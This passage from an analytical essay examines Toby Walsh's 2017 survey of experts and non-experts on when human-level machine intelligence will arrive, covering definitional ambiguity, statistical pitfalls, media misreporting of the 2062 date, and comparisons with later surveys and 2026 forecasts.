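Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most" in their definition, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. Of the 702 occupations in the Oxford study, for example, a machine might be able to do 400 while most people worked in the other 302. Because Walsh reused the definition, his survey has the same ambiguity.

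It could easily matter by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about different shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do:

| What AI would be able to do | Median years until a 50% chance, from 2018 |
|---|---|
| 50% of human tasks, using separate systems | 10 |
| 90% of human tasks, using separate systems | 25 |
| 90% of human tasks, using one broadly capable system | 32.5 |
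| 99% of human tasks, with either approach | 50 |

These questions were about tasks, not professions, so the figures don't translate directly into dates for HLMI. But they show that two people who agree completely about future technology could give dates 40 years apart if one takes "most" to mean just over half and the other nearly all. Walsh's experts and non-experts differed by 22 to 26 years at the 50% level. If non-experts tended to read "most" more loosely, some of that gap would come from their reading of the word rather than their views on AI.

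The definition also doesn't make clear whether "a computer" must be one system that can do everything or could be a collection of specialised programs. In the 2018 survey, requiring a single system for 90% of tasks added seven and a half years. The definition doesn't mention robot bodies either, although many professions involve manual work. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research would contribute most to HLMI, only 4.1% of respondents included robotics. Some may have thought robots would be the easy part, and others may have been thinking mainly about desk jobs.

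### Whether people who expected HLMI sooner saw more jobs at risk

Walsh examined whether people who were cautious about HLMI were also cautious about jobs. He reports a "clear trend" that respondents who gave later dates for HLMI typically marked fewer occupations as at risk. He writes that the experts' caution about jobs "can be explained by" their later dates.

Walsh's evidence is a graph that groups respondents by the date they gave for a 50% chance of human-level AI and plots the average number of jobs each group marked as at risk, with 95% confidence intervals. He doesn't report a correlation or say how many people gave each answer. AI Impacts repeats the finding in its summary without testing it.

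The graph also doesn't separate experts from non-experts, and combining them could create a trend even if, within each group, the date a person gave was unrelated to the number of jobs they marked. In that case, experts would average 30.4 jobs whatever date they gave, and non-experts would average 36.5. If, hypothetically, non-experts made up 80% of the people who answered 2030 but only 30% of those who answered "after 2100", the average would fall from 35.3 jobs to 32.2 between those two answers.

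Statisticians know this problem well. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data*, a study of methods for analysing gene activity, simulated groups with different averages and no correlation within them. Combining the groups produced correlations from −0.56 to 0.48. The overall trend can even be the opposite of the trend within each group, which is known as Simpson's paradox. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue that the paradox is more common than people think.

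Individual job totals varied a lot within each group in Walsh's survey, so even if the dates separated the three groups perfectly, mixing the groups could not by itself produce a correlation between dates and job totals stronger than about −0.27. A stronger correlation would mean that the two were linked within at least one group. The simplest way to check for such a link would be to calculate the correlation separately for AI experts, robotics experts and non-experts.

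Within each group, some link between respondents' dates for HLMI and their answers about jobs seems likely. A person who gives HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2030 would be rather inconsistent to think that few jobs are at risk by 2037. But such a link wouldn't show that the dates explain the answers about jobs. Respondents judged the jobs first, so they may have chosen a date to fit those answers. Or general optimism about technology may have shaped both.

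## How the survey was used, and how it compares with later ones

AI Impacts covers Walsh's survey on a summary page and in a longer list of surveys. The summary page includes the dates for HLMI, the job totals and the four occupations with the largest gaps. AI Impacts also notes there that 75 non-experts are missing from the job results. The page has one clear mistake, which is that the opening line dates the survey to 2016, though the details further down have the right year.

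AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, lists 20 surveys going back to 1972. Walsh's survey is the only one with separate dates for experts and non-experts. The list gives no response rate for his survey because he never published one.

The table is more reliable than the summary above it. According to the summary, surveys since 2016 have put the 10% date in the 2030s, with one exception at 2046. But the table lists 2026 for Walsh's non-experts, and 2029 and 2027 for surveys of researchers in 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts seems to have added the newer rows without revising the summary. Anyone who quotes only the summary will miss that the researchers' 10% dates had moved back into the 2020s.

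### The book and the headline

The survey reached far more people through Walsh's 2018 book, *2062: The World That AI Made*. Walsh told *Baku* magazine that 2062 was the median date from a survey of 300 colleagues. He chose it as the title when he realised that his daughter would be his current age that year.

Publicity and news reports soon left out the survey's uncertainty. The blurb for Walsh's book *2062* says leading experts consider 2062 the year "by which we will have built machines as intelligent as us". The University of New South Wales (UNSW) used similar wording in its press release, *Humanity confronts a defining question* (2018). Walsh then gave a talk at Sydney's Festival of Dangerous Ideas, which UNSW reported under the headline "AI will match human intelligence by 2062 claims UNSW expert". The news agency IANS repeated the claim, and Business Standard in India ran the story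 as *AI will match human intelligence by 2062*.

The word "will" in the headline overstates the odds. The experts gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2062. Their date for a 90% chance, which is closer to what "will" suggests, was after 2100.

The headline also changes what the experts were forecasting. They were asked about machines doing most human professions, but UNSW's article is about AI learning "unique human traits like adaptability, creativity and emotional intelligence". A machine could do most jobs competently without having all of those traits, so the experts might have given a later date for UNSW's version.

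UNSW presents 2062 as Walsh's own prediction and doesn't mention a survey. The festival's description of the same talk, *The end of the world (as we know it)*, correctly credits the date to experts. The review on Mal Warwick on Books explains the 50% figure properly but says Walsh polled 500 professionals, when he polled 301.

Walsh has also described the result imprecisely. In *2062*, an article based on a talk he gave in Shanghai in July 2024, Walsh (2025) describes the survey as one simple question about when computers will "match all human cognitive capabilities". That is a much higher standard than the survey's, which covered only most professions. He adds that very few of the experts thought it would take more than 100 years. But the last year on his questionnaire was 2100, only 83 years after the survey, so the answers don't show whether someone expected HLMI in 2105 or 2300.

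### What Walsh has said since

In February 2025 Walsh still mentioned 2062 without revising it. In *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, he listed much earlier predictions from people who run AI companies: 2025 or 2026 from Elon Musk, 2026 or 2027 from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 2028 from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and 2029 from Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. He then cited his own book to put his "cards on the table". In July, in *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, he gave no year, but thought it reasonable to expect AI to match human intelligence within our children's lifetimes, and possibly within our own.

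Walsh finally gave a new date in *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, a Big Issue article that seems to have been published around the end of 2025. Given recent progress, he writes, he "might update the title today to 2042". He offered this guess in passing and did not survey his colleagues again. The new date is twenty years earlier than the experts' 2062 and much closer to the 2039 that the non-experts gave in 2017.

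### Other surveys of experts

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of AI Fellows provides little information about dates. Its 41% response rate was good for this kind of survey, but AI Impacts leaves the poll's date columns blank because most of the Fellows chose "more than 25 years".

The survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, looks like a much better match. The machine-learning researchers surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Walsh's AI experts gave the same year a few months later, but the matching dates don't necessarily make this a replication.

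Walsh's survey and the one by Grace and colleagues define HLMI differently. Grace and colleagues defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Walsh's definition covers only most professions, requires machines to perform only as well as a typical human, and has no cost condition. A machine that met the definition used by Grace and colleagues would easily meet Walsh's, but a machine could meet Walsh's decades before any met theirs. If both groups of respondents had held the same views and read the definitions carefully, Walsh's respondents should have given an earlier date.

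So either Walsh's experts were more cautious, or the respondents paid little attention to the definitions. The second is quite plausible, because Grace and colleagues found a large inconsistency within their own survey.

Some of the researchers answered questions about HLMI, and others about occupations. The second group first gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated, and finally estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be the same as the date for HLMI or earlier, but it was 75 years later.

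The inconsistency has persisted in later rounds of the survey. In October 2023, Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers and compared them with the 2022 results.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

### Whether asking about jobs first made Walsh's dates later

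Walsh's respondents judged seventy jobs before they gave their dates for HLMI. If thinking about jobs makes people more cautious, this could have made all of their dates later. It might also help explain why his experts gave later dates than the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had no list of jobs.

However, the 75-year gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The two groups in the 2016 survey answered different final questions as well as different earlier ones, so question order may explain only part of the gap. The researchers in the occupations group had also just tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Walsh's respondents were not asked to do this, and the jobs that are hardest to automate matter much less when the question is about "most" professions.

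The job questions could also have influenced the dates by leading respondents to base them on their earlier answers. Walsh's experts had marked 43% of the seventy occupations as at risk by 2037, so they would naturally put "most professions" some time later. The non-experts had marked 52%, and their 50% date was 2039, only two years after 2037. This could be a coincidence, because "at risk" is a weaker claim than "a computer can do it", and the seventy jobs aren't a fair sample of all jobs. But if respondents did use their earlier answers, the list made the gap between experts and non-experts look wider than it would have if Walsh had asked about HLMI alone. Asking half of the respondents the eighth question first would have shown whether this happened.

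### How expert forecasts have changed

The experts' 50% date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts also lists a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers whose 50% date was 2059. Walsh's dates of 2061 and 2065 are similar, although the surveys used different definitions.

The 50% date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a little over a year later. The most likely reason is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two surveys. In 2016, the researchers had expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but by the end of 2022 anyone could get one from a chatbot for free. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the 10% date at 2027, while Walsh's experts had given 2035 and 2033 for an easier standard.

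Even the 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has improved enormously since. They show how far expert opinion had moved by then, but they are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say in December 2026.

### Whether the public still expects faster progress than experts

The readers who came to Walsh's survey from his poker article may not have been typical of the public. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults chosen to represent the population. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The public gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2026, more than thirty years before the date machine-learning researchers gave at the time.

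This makes it hard to attribute all of Walsh's gap to the poker article. But the 2026 figure is less certain than it looks. Zhang and Dafoe asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years, so the earliest year they asked about was 2028. The median answer for that year was 54%, and the 2026 figure comes from fitting a curve to the answers. People who have no idea also tend to give answers near 50%, so some of those who seemed to expect HLMI within ten years may have had no real opinion.

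More recent studies have mostly found the opposite. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. It asked about effects over the next twenty years, the same period as Walsh's job question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, started a panel that asks more than 300 experts and a sample of the public the same questions, about things that can be measured within a few years.

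| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs in the US over 20 years? (Pew, share saying yes) | 39% | 64% |
| Fewer jobs for truck drivers? (Pew, share saying yes) | 62% | 33% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers? (Pew, share saying yes) | 38% | 23% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, median forecast) | 20% | 12% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, median forecast) | 18% | 10% |

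The gap on the speed of AI progress has reversed, and the experts on the panel expect AI to spread faster than the public does. The public is still much more likely to expect fewer jobs overall, but experts are more worried about the jobs of truck drivers and lawyers. For lawyers this is also a reversal, because about 20 percentage points more of Walsh's non-experts than of his experts had marked them as at risk.

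In Walsh's survey, expecting AI sooner and expecting more jobs to be at risk seemed to go together, but Pew's results suggest that people can hold one expectation without the other. Someone can expect AI to destroy jobs without thinking it will soon be very capable, and an AI researcher can expect it to be very capable and also to create new work.

None of these studies repeats Walsh's question, so the size of the reversal is unknown. Pew asked about the number of jobs rather than what machines can do, and the panel's questions about 2030 give little direct evidence about when HLMI will arrive. The pool of experts has also changed. Many people who now publish on AI joined the field after language models became prominent, and they may have joined because they expected rapid progress. Still, I would be surprised if a new survey with Walsh's wording again found experts predicting HLMI two decades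 later than the public.

 

### Forecasts from late 2026

The most confident recent statements come from people who build AI or sell the chips for it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who had previously predicted 2029, announced that AGI "has arrived", after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about the company's GPT-6 Astra model. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, so their statements can't be compared with a forecast of HLMI.

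The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gives more specific forecasts. All its authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is far higher than a typical human's performance in most professions, and the date is more than thirty years earlier than the one Walsh's experts gave. These are the views of a few professional AI forecasters, and they don't show what AI researchers in general think.

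By contrast, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

The first of Walsh's dates is about to pass. His non-experts gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and many professions still involve physical work that machines can't do as well as a typical person. This doesn't prove the non-experts wrong, since their forecast implied a 90% chance that HLMI wouldn't have arrived by then.

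Suppose two people had seemed equally trustworthy, and one had given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 while the other had given it 2%. If it did not arrive, the first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 98%. The odds in favour of the second person would then be 98 to 90, or about 52% to 48%, which is hardly a change. Even someone who had said 50%, like the public in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, would trail the second person by only about 66% to 34%.

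An early arrival would be much more informative. A straight line between the non-experts' 10% and 50% dates implies a chance of about 32% that HLMI arrives by 2033, while Walsh's experts put it at 10% or less. Arrival by then would favour the non-experts' forecast by at least three to one.
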